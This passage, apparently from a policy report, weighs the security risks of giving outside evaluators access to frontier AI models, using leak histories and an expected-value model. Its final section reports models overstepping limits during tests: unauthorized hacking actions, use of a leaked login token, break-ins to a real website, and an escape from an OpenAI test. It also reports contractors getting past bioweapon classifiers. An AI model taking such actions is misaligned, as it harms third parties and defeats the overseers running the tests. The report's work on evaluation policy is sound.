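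OpenAI and Anthropic may be in that position. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a December 4 *Financial Times* story on RAND assessments that placed both companies at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had no access to its internal systems. But Anthropic had said in its August risk report that its safeguards didn't cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers using previously unknown flaws, and that no frontier developer met that standard. The blog ai.rud.is (2026) notes that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring doesn't cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computer clusters.

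The risk of theft through evaluators matters even if a foreign government could steal the weights anyway. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a state steals a model, and evaluators create an independent 1% chance of theft. The total chance rises from 20% to 20.8%, an increase of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1 point if there were no state threat. A leak through evaluators could also be worse, because a thief who posts the weights online gives them to everyone, while a government would probably keep them to itself.

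Weak security is a better argument for fixing the security than for refusing access to outside researchers, but some of the fixes would also make outside research harder. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, said that companies would need to isolate their systems and restrict employees' access to sensitive information (Mehta, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026). A company that denies most of its own engineers access to the model weights will be reluctant to give access to outside evaluators.

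### Leaks by outsiders, insiders and hackers

Past leaks suggest that what people can take away matters more than whether they are employees.

| Source of the leak | Case | What got out |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders with a copy | Meta's LLaMA, 2023; a Mistral model, 2024 | The weights, permanently |
| Outsiders with remote access | Anthropic's data contractors, 2026 | Use of a model with fewer safeguards, but no weights |
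| Insiders, by accident | Microsoft's AI researchers, 2023 | 38 terabytes of confidential data |
| Insiders, allegedly on purpose | A software engineer at Motorola | Confidential material, sent to China |
| Hackers | Operation Aurora, against Google and others | Trade secrets |
| Hackers using a supplier | The retailer Target | Financial data on 110 million customers |

The two weight leaks are the strongest evidence for caution. Meta gave LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had put it online. An employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a Mistral model. In both cases, the company had let the weights leave its own computers and had no way to get them back.

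The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic found out only through an outside tip in April, then contained the problem within 90 minutes. The contractors could have done serious harm in those two weeks, but they couldn't keep the model because they had only API access.

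There is no well-known case of a safety evaluator stealing or leaking a frontier model's weights, but this is only slightly reassuring because hardly any evaluators have had the opportunity. Even 30 deep assessments without a leak would rule out only a leak rate above about 10% per assessment, by the 3/*n* rule for trials without a failure.

### An expected-value comparison

Access is worth giving if its expected benefit is greater than its expected cost:

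*qB* > *rH* + *C*

- *q* is the chance that the research gets a serious flaw fixed that the company would otherwise have missed.
- *B* is the harm that the fix prevents.
- *r* is the added chance of theft or serious misuse.
- *H* is the harm from that theft or misuse.
- *C* is the cost in staff time.

Suppose *B* is 100 and *H* is 1,000. *H* is larger because a company can repair a flawed model but can't recall a stolen one. The numbers in the table are also invented, but their ranking follows from what each arrangement lets people see and take away.

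| Arrangement | *q* | *r* | *C* | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote API with grey-box extras | 4% | 0.01% | 0.5 | 4 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 3.4 |
| Secure enclave | 6% | 0.02% | 1 | 6 − 0.2 − 1 = 4.8 |
| On-site work | 10% | 0.1% | 3 | 10 − 1 − 3 = 6 |
| Copy of the weights | 11% | 3% | 0.5 | 11 − 30 − 0.5 = −19.5 |

Whether an arrangement is worthwhile depends mainly on the added chance of theft or misuse, *r*, which varies 300-fold between the arrangements, while the chance of a useful fix varies less than threefold. Giving researchers a copy of the weights would be worthwhile only if *r* were below about 1%. On-site work would stop being worthwhile if *r* rose above 0.7%, seven times the figure in the table.

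The harm from a theft matters too. If *H* were 10,000 instead of 1,000, on-site work would have a net value of −3, and the enclave would be the best choice at 3. But a model that dangerous in a thief's hands probably also has more dangerous flaws. If *B* also rose tenfold, on-site work would be worth 87 and would be best again. Apart from staff costs, the best choice therefore depends on how much worse a theft would be than a missed flaw, not on how dangerous the model is overall.

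Nobody has measured *r*. Companies would need about 3,000 assessments without a leak to show from experience alone that it is below 0.1%. For now, they have to estimate *r* from the safeguards.

### What each arrangement protects

When researchers use a remote API, the weights stay with the company, so the main dangers are stolen login details and misuse of a helpful-only model. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically and give each person only the access their role requires. These measures would limit the damage from stolen login details, but they wouldn't stop an approved tester from asking the model for something dangerous.

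A secure enclave protects both sides' secrets, but the company can't notice misuse if it can't see the evaluator's questions. The two sides could agree that the enclave will release only scores, which would make misuse much harder but would also stop the evaluator from reading unexpected answers.

A company that hosts researchers on site can make its model weights harder to steal by limiting how fast data leaves its hardware. RAND says the weights of frontier models can take up terabytes. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying one terabyte would take about 116 days, but the same connection would carry far more text than a team could read. Researchers who study activations produce much more data, so they would have to analyze it on the company's computers. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether such limits work well or get in the way of legitimate use.

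On-site work protects trade secrets less well. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) mainly recommends compartmentalization, which means dividing secrets so that few people know all of them. According to the full RAND report, such insights are harder to protect than weights. The stakes may also be high. Faisal reports that the US National Security Agency warned on December 2 that AI companies had made undisclosed discoveries that threaten widely used encryption.

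Companies can reasonably cite compartmentalization to keep an evaluator who studies monitoring away from unrelated research, but not to keep her from the engineers who run the monitors, since she is there to examine their work.

Giving researchers a copy of a model's weights allows them the most independence, but the LLaMA leak shows how little control the company keeps. Sharing the weights makes sense mainly for models whose theft would do little harm, such as old ones that open-weight models have overtaken.

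None of these arrangements removes the risk completely, but a small risk can be worth taking, so the remaining risk is not enough on its own to rule out deep access. With on-site work and well-designed remote access, companies can probably keep most of the research value without letting the weights leave. The case against giving researchers copies of the most capable models is much stronger.

None of the four arrangements solves the separate problem of publication. A researcher can find a dangerous jailbreak under any of them, and the usual remedy is to delay publishing the details or leave them out. Carlini and colleagues, for example, published their method but withheld one number.

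### The August 2026 changes

In the summer of 2026, the main security failures in outside testing came from the models and the test environments rather than from dishonest evaluators. OpenAI (2026) described two cases on August 4.

The first was the AISI hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. Two of the 19 incidents involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, it used a GitHub login token that another company's model had left in public. In the other, it exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, though the setup didn't work. AISI hadn't told the models how they could use their internet access. Its staff noticed the problem after three days, contained it within about an hour, and told OpenAI six days later.

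The other case happened at Irregular, a security testing company. Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real website, so a model broke into the real site. In July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by Claude models. Those also followed a configuration mistake in an outside test environment, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

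OpenAI responded by announcing a review of its approach to outside testing. It said it would look at:

- how it identifies high-risk tests and agrees on their scope
- how it decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards
- what it expects on isolation, login details and monitoring
- when evaluators must stop a test, and how quickly they must report an incident

This was a plan for a review, not finished rules, so its effect on evaluators depends on what OpenAI does with it.

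OpenAI presents the review as prudent, saying that more capable models need safer test environments and that it wants to preserve rigorous independent testing. The incidents support this, since clear limits, an isolated network and a rule for stopping would probably have prevented most of the harm, and they would restrict most tests only slightly. OpenAI also wasn't excluding outsiders, as OpenAI (2026) had said a week earlier that METR and Redwood Research were assessing the Hugging Face attack.

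The review could limit outside scrutiny. To measure how well a model can hack, an evaluator has to test it with its safeguards off, and a realistic test may need some internet access. If OpenAI becomes stricter about granting these conditions, it will have more control over which dangers outsiders can measure, and it can give security as the reason. Its later dispute with Apollo was more about scope than security, but it shows how narrow access could keep outsiders from reaching a conclusion.

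Both views can be right about different parts of the review. Isolating a test network lowers *r* in the comparison above and barely changes *q*. Refusing to switch off safeguards also lowers *r*, but it can make a test of dangerous abilities almost useless. OpenAI couldn't avoid the problem by running all such tests itself, because the models that attacked Hugging Face escaped from one of OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI could make the stricter rules easier to trust by publishing how many requests for weaker safeguards it refuses, and why.
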